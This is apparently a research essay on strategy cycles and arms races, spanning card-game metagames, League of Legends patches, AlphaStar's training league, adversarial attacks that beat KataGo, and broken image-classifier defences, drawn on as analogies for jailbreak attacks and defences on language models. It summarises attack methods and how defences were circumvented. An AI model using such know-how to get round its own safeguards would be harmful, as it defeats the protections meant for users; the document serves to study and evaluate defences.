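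The explanation doesn't fit the payoff table well. Mega Absol's share among the 14 decks would have to grow from 7% to about 30% before Grimmsnarl's expected win rate fell to the average. Players may have dropped Grimmsnarl because they expected more Mega Absol, but the replicator equation doesn't account for foresight. The test also covers only three directions, and random guessing would get at least two of them right half the time.

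### Hearthstone after a rule change

Three weeks of results can show that decks beat one another in a ring, but a longer record is needed to see whether players move round it over time. Zuparic, Khuu and Zach (2020), in *Information theory and player archetype choice in Hearthstone*, used weekly reports on the online card game from December 2016 to December 2019. Between 2,000 and 5,000 players contributed data each week, and the reports cover 166 types of deck.

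They measured the variety of decks with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of games in which players used deck *i*. Four equally popular decks have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has 70% of the games and the others 10% each, entropy falls to 1.36 bits, about the same as for 2.6 equally popular decks. Entropy is highest when all decks are equally popular, and it is zero when everyone plays the same one.

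Variety usually jumped after the publisher changed the game, then shrank until the next change. Zuparic and colleagues interpret the jump as experimentation and the decline as players settling on the decks that worked. But variety fell after patches in July and September 2017 that weakened a few strong cards, and after two large releases of new cards, in December 2018 and April 2019. Small patches soon after those two releases raised it again.

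This pattern looks more like repeated settling than a cycle, but distinguishing the two requires knowing which decks gained and lost share, which entropy doesn't measure. A population that moves from 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors to 60% paper, 20% scissors and 20% rock has the same entropy before and after, even though it is cycling.

In April 2017, a release that added 135 new cards and retired 208 old ones from the standard format led players to take up a deck called Token Druid. It did very well against another deck, Crystal Rogue, which was one of the hardest opponents for a third, Jade Druid. In July the publisher weakened Crystal Rogue's central card, and players abandoned the deck. With one of its hardest opponents gone, Jade Druid became more firmly established. Token Druid had lost one of its easiest opponents and eventually disappeared.

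The patch changed one card, but it also affected decks that didn't use that card, through their matchups. If attacks on language models are linked in a similar way, blocking one family of attacks could make another more or less useful, even if the defence against that other family stayed the same.

Zuparic and colleagues also estimated how much recent results explain what people play. They assumed that players tend to switch to decks that were popular the week before or that beat the deck they had been using. They also assumed that players are twice as likely to choose a deck from the same character class, because learning a new class and collecting its cards take effort. In most weeks, this behaviour accounted for about 20% of the entropy. The figure dropped sharply after large card releases but barely changed after small patches.

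The 20% estimates how much a player's last deck would reveal about the next one, given each week's actual deck shares and an assumed rule for switching. It does not measure how well the model forecasts. The study did not follow individual players to check the rule. Part of the drop after a release is automatic, because a new deck has no earlier popularity or win rate for players to respond to.

### A Magic deck and its counters

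Adaptation is easier to isolate in Magic, because several large tournaments can take place between card releases. Karsten (2026), in *Metagame Mentor*, a weekly column on the game's tournament site, reports that 45% of players at a leading event, Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed, brought decks with a card called Badgermole Cub. Much of the rest of the field had prepared for them, and the Cub decks won only 40% of their matches against other decks. Of two counters, Izzet Spellementals won 80% of its matches against Cub decks and 63% of its other matches, while Temur Harmonizer won 82% and 53%.

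The winning deck, Dimir Excruciator, was not a specialised counter. It did about equally well against Cub decks and the rest of the field.

Two weeks later, Cub decks had fallen to 15% of the field at the South American championship in Santiago. Karsten found that they were back to 40% the following weekend at Arena Championship 11, an online tournament. The table shows these swings as percentages of each field. The last column combines the Arena event with the United States and Canadian championships held that weekend, which Karsten analysed together.

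| | Pro Tour | Santiago | Arena | Arena, US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Cub decks | 45 | 15 | 40 | not reported |
| Simic Rhythm (uses Cub) | 15.7 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| Mono-Green Landfall (uses Cub) | 2.0 | 6.6 | 21.8 | 9.9 |
| Izzet Spellementals (counter) | 4.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Temur Harmonizer (counter) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Izzet Lessons | 4.2 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

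I calculated the Pro Tour figure for each single deck by dividing its number of players by the 306 decks entered. That total comes from *The Spiciest Standard Decklists from Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed* (Karsten, 2026).

Izzet Spellementals fell and recovered along with Cub decks, as expected of a counter. Player counts don't show Temur Harmonizer fading in the same way, although Karsten describes it as doing so. Five people played it at the Pro Tour and five in Santiago, where the field was smaller. It did become less successful, winning only 32% of its matches in Santiago.

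Mono-Green Landfall usually loses to Simic Rhythm, and almost nobody brought it to the Pro Tour, where Simic Rhythm was the most popular deck. Once Simic Rhythm had declined, Landfall won 65% of its matches in Santiago, and a week later it was the most popular deck at the Arena event. By then Simic Rhythm was coming back.

No new cards came out between the Pro Tour and the Arena event, so players were responding to one another. But the size of the swings is misleading, because different people entered each tournament. Three Cub decks (Simic Rhythm, Mono-Green Landfall and Bant Airbending) together made up 12% of the field in Santiago and 35% at the Arena event, but only 20% across all three tournaments that weekend. Some of the apparent rebound comes from the Arena players' unusually strong preference for Cub decks.

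Izzet Lessons comes closest to completing a cycle. According to Magic.gg's *Day Two Highlights at Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed*, it had dominated the World Championship, but Rhythm decks displaced it in the month before the Pro Tour, partly thanks to a new card. By late February, Izzet Lessons was the most popular deck again. Karsten's remarks suggest that matchups could sustain the cycle: Simic Rhythm is strong against Izzet Lessons, Izzet Spellementals beats Simic Rhythm, and Izzet Lessons tends to beat Izzet Spellementals. However, he doesn't give win rates for these pairings, and the new card also contributed to the first shift.

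Another old strategy returned in May. Many Landfall players had added white cards to the mono-green deck, mainly for a spell that removes creatures. In the middle of the month, this Selesnya version made up 13.8% of the field and the original 2.8%. Then Four-Color Control, a deck with almost no creatures to remove, grew more popular. At the next round of tournaments, Karsten found that the original had risen to 7.1% and the Selesnya version had fallen to 4.4%. The original won 56% of its matches, and the Selesnya version won 48%. Players had gone back to an earlier deck because their opponents' decks had changed, as they would in a cycle.

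### Popularity lags behind performance

Players have plenty of information about which decks are winning. Samuel Maher, a tournament player quoted in Magic.gg's *The Week That Was*, advises tracking how often people play each deck and how often it wins. Even so, a successful deck can take weeks to become popular.

Izzet Prowess made up only 4.1% of the field at the late-February tournaments but won 60.0% of its matches. By mid-March, Karsten found it at 16.1% of the field with a win rate of 57.4%. In late May it made up 22.4% of the field and won 54.1% of its matches. As the deck became more popular, its win rate fell, probably in part because opponents were preparing for it. Its popularity was therefore a poor measure of its strength, understating it in February and overstating its remaining advantage in May.

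Karsten still ranked Izzet Prowess first in July, with 21.1% on a measure that combines popularity and wins, although players knew several ways to beat it. They had taken up Momo White for this purpose in March, and in May a new deck called Jeskai Lessons won 108 of 178 matches against it. In a simple cycle, these decks would have displaced Izzet Prowess.

Counters to Izzet Prowess also have to face the rest of the field, and Momo White won only 48.7% of its matches overall in March. Selesnya Offense has the advantage over Izzet Prowess but struggles against Izzet Spellementals, so the more people play it, the better Spellementals does. Izzet Prowess players also changed their decks, adding creatures that are hard to remove. The metagame looks closer to settling, with one strong deck on top and several counters limiting its success, than to cycling from one leader to the next.

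Dragapult's position in Pokémon could be a late stage of the same process, with players sticking with a deck that used to win. Three weeks of data can't confirm this. Ramos and Soria suggest other reasons, including familiarity, the difficulty of getting cards, and a tournament format that can reward consistent results over a high average.

Popular decks may also attract weaker players. Ramos and Soria calculate that Dragapult's true expected win rate would be 50% if weaker players had lowered its win rate by 3.4 points in every matchup. They think a skill gap of more than 5 points is unlikely, but this does not rule out a gap of 3.4. A gap of only one or two points would be enough to bring Dragapult up to the 48% average. Its low win rate may therefore be due as much to weaker players as to the deck itself.

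### New cards, retired cards and true cycles

How long a deck lasts depends heavily on whether the publisher retires old cards. *How the Business Model of Customisable Card Games Influences Player Engagement* (Hodge, Sephton and colleagues, 2018) compared three games. Android: Netrunner sold packs with fixed contents and retired no cards during the study period. Magic and Hearthstone both sold random packs, but Magic regularly retired old cards, while Hearthstone kept them in play for almost the whole period.

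The study used about 85,000 decks that players uploaded to community websites between 2012 and 2016. For each game, Hodge and colleagues sorted the decks into 50 groups, based on how many cards a player would have to add, remove or swap to turn one deck into another. They then tracked each group's share of new decks month by month.

In Netrunner, most groups of decks stayed in use throughout, with short bursts of interest after releases. One group rose from 27 new decks to 125 when a major pack came out in May 2014, then fell to 49 a month later. In Magic, most groups were popular for about 12 months and then disappeared. One fell from 304 new decks in August 2013 to 72 in September and one in October. Hearthstone was in between, with some decks fading over many months.

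Hodge and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to how each game distributes its cards, but also say that card retirement probably explains the abrupt endings in Magic. Retirement seems the better explanation, since players can't keep using a deck once its cards are illegal. The study can't separate the two causes because it covers only three games, which differ in many other ways. It also counts decks that people uploaded for discussion, and tournament players often keep their best decks secret.

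Retiring cards prevents long cycles, because players can't bring an old deck back into a format that has banned its cards, however well it would do against the current field. New releases have a similar effect when they make old decks too weak to return. Over a year or more, then, most of the turnover in these games is a response to the publisher's changes. The Hearthstone data fit this, since most changes in deck variety came straight after changes to the game.

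Over a few weeks with a fixed set of cards, players respond to one another and some decks return as a result, most clearly Mono-Green Landfall in May. But the swings are irregular, the same players don't attend every event, and none of these records shows a group of decks completing the same cycle twice before new cards arrive. The matchups in these games could support a cycle, but publishers rarely leave the cards unchanged long enough to show whether one would last.

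A researcher could test this by playing winning lists from successive tournaments against one another, as in a cross-round table. All the lists should come from the period between two card releases. Attack results on language models should likewise come from a single model version, because results that span several versions would mix the effects of the new models with the way attackers and filters respond to each other.

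## Esports and Go: patches, training leagues and repeated exploits

Card-game publishers mostly change the metagame by adding and retiring cards. Riot Games, which publishes the online team game League of Legends, changes it more directly by weakening whatever dominates.

### League of Legends: the publisher also moves

In League of Legends, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character called a champion. Before a game, the teams choose their champions and ban others they don't want to face. The developer, Riot Games, changes champions' strength through software updates called patches. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) reports 62 patches in match data from mid-2014 to the end of 2016, or about one every two weeks.

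A champion's presence is the share of games in which a team picks or bans it. Under criteria Riot published in 2020, a champion is due for weakening if its presence at a major international event reaches 90% in one patch, or 80% in two consecutive patches. Riot considers a champion with presence below 5% underpowered, but doesn't always strengthen it.

Riot also runs the World Championship and releases a patch shortly before it. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) studied how these late changes affected teams at the ten championships from 2016 to 2025. For each team, Kwak took the champions it had picked in the previous 100 days and checked how Riot had changed them in patches the team had not yet played. An AI model classified 1,090 changes from the patch notes, and its labels matched Kwak's on 89% of a sample of 120.

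On average, 33% of a team's earlier picks were champions that Riot had since weakened, and 8% were champions it had strengthened. Riot weakened 52% of the top 10% of champions by presence and strengthened 1% of them. It weakened 6% of the bottom 80% and strengthened 23%. Teams that relied on the most popular champions therefore lost the most from these changes.

From the regional games to the championship, the presence of champions that the patches weakened fell by 12.6 percentage points, and the presence of those they strengthened rose by 7.8. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because a champion at its peak has more room to fall than to rise. It is unclear whether the patches changed who won. In an evenly matched game, a team that the patches favoured by one standard deviation more than its opponent was 1.3 percentage points more likely to win, but the margin of error runs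 from −0.9 to +3.7.

Players also adapt to the patches. Against the one-third of teams that gained most from strengthened champions, opponents banned those champions 0.22 times per game. Kwak's expected rate was 0.10, based on how often teams banned the same champions in the tournament's other games.

A publisher that follows a rule like Riot's can create a full cycle even if no strategies beat one another in a ring. Suppose three champions have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the stronger always beats the weaker, and everyone plays the strongest. With each patch, the publisher takes two points from the strongest champion and gives one to each of the others, so each champion is the strongest once every three patches.

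| | Champion A | Champion B | Champion C | Most played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Patch 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Patch 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

Patches could move play from champion A to B to C and back to A, even with a clear ranking of champions within every patch. A record of what people played would show the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, but play would stay where it was if the publisher stopped making changes, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it could go on circling under fixed rules.

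Something similar has happened in the real game. Lucian and Vayne are champions that usually compete for the same position in a team. He and colleagues found that both champions' win rates moved above and below 50% and tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.46). Lucian's win rate rose after Riot strengthened the champion in patch 4.12, slipped a little when Riot strengthened Vayne in patch 4.13, and dropped after Riot weakened Lucian in patch 4.21. Without the patch notes, one might think that players had been switching between two strategies and their counters.

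Between patches, play seems to settle. *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017) describes this pattern in Dota 2, a similar game. A major patch sets off weeks of experiments, but towards the end of the patch's life many teams use the same strategies and play "approaches a state of equilibrium". The paper draws on experience of the game and gives no measurements, but the Hearthstone data showed the same rise and fall in variety.

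Old opponents disappear in these games because the publisher replaces them with new versions. A team may remember how to play a champion that Riot weakened years ago, but its results against the old version don't reliably predict its results against the new one. Riot weakens popular champions and strengthens neglected ones. Training a language model against the most common jailbreak resembles the weakening, but no developer wants to strengthen neglected attacks.

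### AlphaStar: keeping old opponents in training

Game-playing programs can go in circles even when the publisher doesn't change the game. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each type of army has others that beat it. DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play the game, and had to deal with a known weakness of self-play, which is that a program training against itself can cycle through the same strategies.

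In a game with rings, a program can keep beating its latest version without getting stronger overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes this to forgetting. The program no longer plays its older versions, so training doesn't penalize it for losing the skill to beat them.

One solution, fictitious self-play, is to train a program against all its earlier versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting mixture of strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time. They built a league of programs instead.

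All the programs in the league, which Vinyals and colleagues call agents, first learn to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then learn at the same time. StarCraft II has three playable races, and each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system regularly saves copies of them, which stop learning but remain available as opponents. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

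To choose among past opponents, the league favours those that the learner has trouble beating. If the learner beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent gets a weight of

(1 − *x*)^*p*

where a larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* is 2 and the learner beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. An opponent that the learner always beats gets none. This could let the learner forget an old opponent unnoticed, but the league keeps re-estimating win rates between its players. If the learner starts losing to an old opponent, that opponent comes back into training. The league is in effect keeping its own cross-round table and using it to decide what to practise.

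Main agents have to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the weighting rule. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat. Main agents never start again from scratch.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents and don't need to beat any other agents. If one wins less than 20% of its games, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, favouring those close to its own level. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point, a model trained to imitate human players. The exploiter then has to find a weakness again, and may find a different one.

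League exploiters search for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Each exploiter trains against all past players, and the system saves a copy of it when it beats every one of them more than 70% of the time or reaches its time limit. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of being reset.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and less training. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824, even though most players could beat these specialists. Across these three setups, a measure of how well each whole league performed against the others rose from 6% to 35% to 62%.

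Another experiment varied the opponents and used no exploiters. For each method, the table shows the Elo rating and the program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | about 70% |
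| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

A program that trained only against its current version became strong, but it usually forgot how to beat at least one earlier version and lost to it more often than it won. Training only against past versions prevented most of this forgetting but left the program much weaker after the same amount of training. Training against a mixture of current and past versions avoided both problems.

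The full league doesn't seem to have cycled. Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium of all its players at different times and found that recent players made up most of the mix, whereas in a cycle old players would have come back into it. One player, for example, entered the mix when the system created it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players beat it completely. Main exploiters also became less successful over time.

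This evidence covers only strategies that the league found or that DeepMind tested separately. AlphaStar later ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server, but it played anonymously, so its opponents couldn't study it and prepare a counter. Vinyals and colleagues say the ranking doesn't directly measure how well the program would hold up under repeated play.

### KataGo: an exploit against a superhuman program

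Researchers did run that kind of test in Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of stones by filling every empty point beside them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which had learned mainly through self-play. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its output on any position but had no access to the network's internals. The attacker acted as a main exploiter, except that KataGo was no longer training and could not adapt.

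KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits. By one estimate, a recent version is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to defend it. This attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

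Wang and colleagues named the cyclic attack for the shape the stones form, not for cycles of strategy, so "circle attack" is clearer.

The attackers were terrible at Go and lost to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo, which beats even professionals. Amateurs, the attackers and KataGo therefore form a ring. This doesn't contradict Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, which suggests that rings should be rare among the strongest players of a game like Go. The attackers are weak players with one skill, which KataGo rarely or never met while playing itself.

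### Defences, and what happened when they faced new attacks

KataGo's developers began retraining it in December 2022, with 0.08% of its practice games starting from positions where a circle attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tested two defences of their own. The first alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

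The table shows the share of games the attacker won, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets where known. The results for May 2023 and for the passing rule come from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Old attack before | Old attack after | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 99.9% (no search) | 0% (no search) | 96% (4,096) |
| Retraining to May 2023 | 97% (4,096) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
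| Retraining to December 2023 | 97% (4,096) | 0% | Circle: 65% (4,096); gift: 91% (512) |
| Retraining to May 2024 | Circle: 65% (4,096); gift: 91% (512) | Circle: 3% (4,096); gift: 0% (512) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | 97% (4,096) | A few per cent | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 97% (4,096) | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and ends up losing far more. Every other new attack in the table is a variant of the circle attack.

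Each defence stopped nearly all the attacks it was meant to stop, but failed against a newly trained attacker. The defences still helped. Two further attackers won 81% and 91% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original circle attack's win rate had fallen much less as search increased.

However, the nine rounds weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At equal search, the original version won 66% of its games against the later one. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength in return for better protection. A chatbot's developer facing a similar trade-off could loosen old protections to recover performance.

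### Did the old attacks come back?

Tseng and colleagues built a cross-round table from their nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new defender.

With at least 16 visits a move, defenders usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. Attackers could also beat earlier defenders, and the final attacker beat every defender in the series. By the tests for a cycle, this is an arms race. But the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly even against the defenders they had trained on. Because the final attacker beat those same defenders, Tseng and colleagues think the three attackers had got stuck on a poor strategy.

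KataGo's own retraining also looks like an arms race. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 35% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, while the attacker trained against the December version won 27%.

Each recovery of the circle attacks against KataGo came from a new variant, but counting them all as one strategy would make it look as if the same attack kept failing and recovering. At 4,096 visits, their win rate was 97% in 2022, close to zero once retraining had dealt with the original attack, and 47% after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. It reached 65% against the December 2023 version of KataGo, fell to 3% after more retraining, and rose to 75% with the next variant. Reports on language models often group jailbreaks into broad families, which can create the same false impression.

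A feature of an attack can return without the old attack working again. In rounds 4 to 6, the attackers kept a small group of their own stones inside KataGo's ring. They changed this inner group in rounds 7 and 8, and the round 9 attacker went back to a small one. But the round 9 defender beat the attackers from rounds 4 to 6, so the small inner group alone doesn't explain why the round 9 attack worked. A human player would find all these variants about equally easy to stop.

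### Who remembered what

The defender in the nine-round experiment kept training on games against old attackers because KataGo trains on a moving window of recent games, and the window happened to be large enough to hold every game from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues think this helped the defender keep beating old attackers. They didn't test a shorter window, so the experiment can't show whether the defender would otherwise have forgotten how to beat them and allowed a cycle to start.

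The attacker kept past games for less time, and those from one round dropped out of the window during the next. It apparently didn't need the games against old defenders, because its new attack variants still beat them.

A later attacker doesn't always beat earlier defenders. Wang and colleagues trained their original attacker against a series of KataGo versions. An early form of the attacker beat an early version of KataGo but did badly against later ones, and the finished attacker did badly against the early version. Either the attacker had forgotten its old method, or it had never learned one that worked on both. This resembles a cycle, where later attackers do worse against older defenders, but KataGo was changing through ordinary training, not in response to the attacks.

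The main KataGo project's developers keep a growing collection of positions for the program to practise. They added examples that Go players found online and, in February 2024, positions from the two attacks on the December version. KataGo therefore trains on attacks that somebody has already found, while AlphaStar's league also had exploiters searching for new ones throughout training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with many different opponents might protect Go programs better, but they didn't test it.

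Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took the equivalent of 5,114 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 282 for the defenders. In round 3, for instance, the defender needed 10 days to learn to stop the previous attack, and the attacker needed 273 to find the next. Attacks still took much less computing than building KataGo in the first place. The final attacker's total training used 26% as much computing as the final defender's, including KataGo's original training, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits used 5%.

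These costs don't show whether attacks became harder to find from round to round, because Tseng and colleagues stopped some attackers early and let others run longer.

### A different network

Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the circle weakness. It learned only from its own games, yet even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. They conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that evaluates positions as it does.

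Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their hybrid cut what they call the attack probability to 24%, from 70% for a purely convolutional network. They measured this on a static set of 24 existing games by the original circle attacker and didn't train a new attacker against the hybrid. The vision transformer also did well against the original attacker, but then lost 78% of its games to a retrained one.

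## Image classifiers: contests and broken defences from 2017 onwards

Defences in Go looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against them. Researchers defending image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, had run into the same problem several years earlier.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit how far an attacker may change each colour value, commonly to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with full access to the classifier can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and use it to change the image in small steps that increase the error. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, and the attack success rate per image is the remaining share.

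### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. Non-targeted attacks had to alter images so that a classifier gave them any wrong label, targeted attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, and defences had to label the altered images correctly. Attackers couldn't see the defences or test images on them, so they used changes that fooled their own classifiers and hoped these would fool others too.

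Teams could test their programs in three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, before the final deadline of 1 October. The final round used 5,000 secret images and drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack on the images, then ran every defence on the results. A non-targeted attack *a* scored

(1 / (|*D*| × *N*)) × Σ [*d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) ≠ *L*ₖ]

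where *D* is the set of defences, *N* is the number of images, and the sum runs over every defence *d* and every image *I*ₖ with its true label *L*ₖ. The bracket is 1 if the defence mislabels the altered image and 0 if it doesn't. Defences earned a point for each correct label, averaged over all attacks in the same way.

The table shows selected results as percentages. Results for defences are robust accuracy, and results for attacks are the share of images that fooled the defence.

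| Entry | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence: TSAIL (1st) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| Defence: Rafael Moraes (24th) | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Defence: best baseline (56th) | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Non-targeted attack: TSAIL (1st) | 78.2 | 13.6 |
| Non-targeted attack: Sangxia (2nd) | 77.7 | 34.1 |

TSAIL also won the targeted track, with an average of 40%. Its defence used a neural network to remove the attacker's changes before classification. The team trained this network on 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

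The winning defence stopped most attacks, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. An attacker free to choose would use that attack every time, so the defence's average score greatly overstates the protection it offers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the baseline defence, also points out this gap between average and worst-case accuracy. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst case, the entry in 24th place would have won.

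The defences also benefited from being secret. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the published version of TSAIL's method with full access to it. They reduced its accuracy to 0% while changing each colour value by at most 4, the smallest limit in the contest.

### Was there a ranking or a ring?

Kurakin and colleagues report that the best entries beat the baselines by a wider margin with each round. But the organisers ran each round's entries only against one another, so no table compares entries from different rounds.

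The chapter doesn't include the final payoff table either, but the averages and worst cases it gives are enough to rule out a single ranking. One attack fooled TSAIL's defence on 88% of images, while no attack fooled Moraes's on more than 46%. TSAIL's defence had the higher average, so it must have done better than Moraes's against other attacks. Which of the two leading attacks did better also depended on the defence. TSAIL's attack fooled at least one defence on only 14% of images, while Sangxia's fooled every defence on at least 34%. These reversals don't prove that there was a ring, and Moraes's defence can't have been part of one because no attack fooled it on more than half the images.

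A smaller payoff table does contain a ring. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defence track, built attacks on different groups of classifiers and tested them with a limit of 16. Some of the classifiers had been adversarially trained, in this case on altered images. The table gives the percentage of images each defender got wrong.

| Defender | Attack built on ordinary classifiers | Attack built on adversarially trained classifiers | Attack built on both |
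|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary classifier | 80.6 | 21.9 | 62.5 |
| Four adversarially trained classifiers | 28.8 | 100 | 99.4 |
| The same four, with a smoothing filter | 35.0 | 39.4 | 43.1 |

The first attack beats the ordinary classifier but not the adversarially trained ones, and the second attack does the reverse. The attack built on both kinds of classifier beats both defenders, so attackers have no reason to cycle between the first two. The smoothing filter then holds all three attacks below 50%, though it protects slightly less well against the first.

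According to Berdibekov, attackers responded during the contest with smoother changes that fooled such filters on up to 50–60% of images. Each side had answered the other with something new, as in an arms race. Berdibekov built the second and third attacks on the same four classifiers they were meant to fool, an advantage that contest attackers lacked.

### Two sets of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Six failed completely and one failed partly.

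All seven had the same weakness, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or steps with no usable slope. Attacks that followed the gradient failed, but the adversarial examples still existed. The researchers found them by averaging over the randomness or replacing the steps that had no usable slope with smooth approximations.

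| Defence from ICLR 2018 | Claimed robust accuracy (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | over 60 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | 33 | 0 |

The defence that came second in the NIPS contest also used random resizing and padding. Attacks cut the accuracy of two further defences to 0% and 5%. Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on images of handwritten digits. The two defences that withstood attack both used adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

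Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. The table covers six that they tested on CIFAR-10.

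| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 44 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55 | 37 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50 | 0.2 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 |
| ME-Net | 35 | 15 |

The limit was about 8 for all of these except ensemble diversity, where it was about 2.5. Mixup inference looks the least damaged, but its underlying classifier already scored 42.5% without the defence. Another defence was claimed to detect 71% of adversarial examples but ended up detecting none.

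Many of these defences had passed adaptive tests because their designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others ran their attacks for too few steps or made mistakes in the code. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques, which they fitted to each defence. Nasr and colleagues later ran the same kind of check on language-model defences.

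### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Fitting an attack to every new defence takes expert work, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard suite called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. If any of the four fools the classifier on an image, that image counts as a failure for the defence. AutoAttack computes new changes for each classifier, so it is more demanding than a static set of attack images.

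Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight of those. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.9% and another from 64.3% to zero. Most of the others lost only a few points, so a lower result often reflected optimistic testing in the original paper rather than a broken defence.

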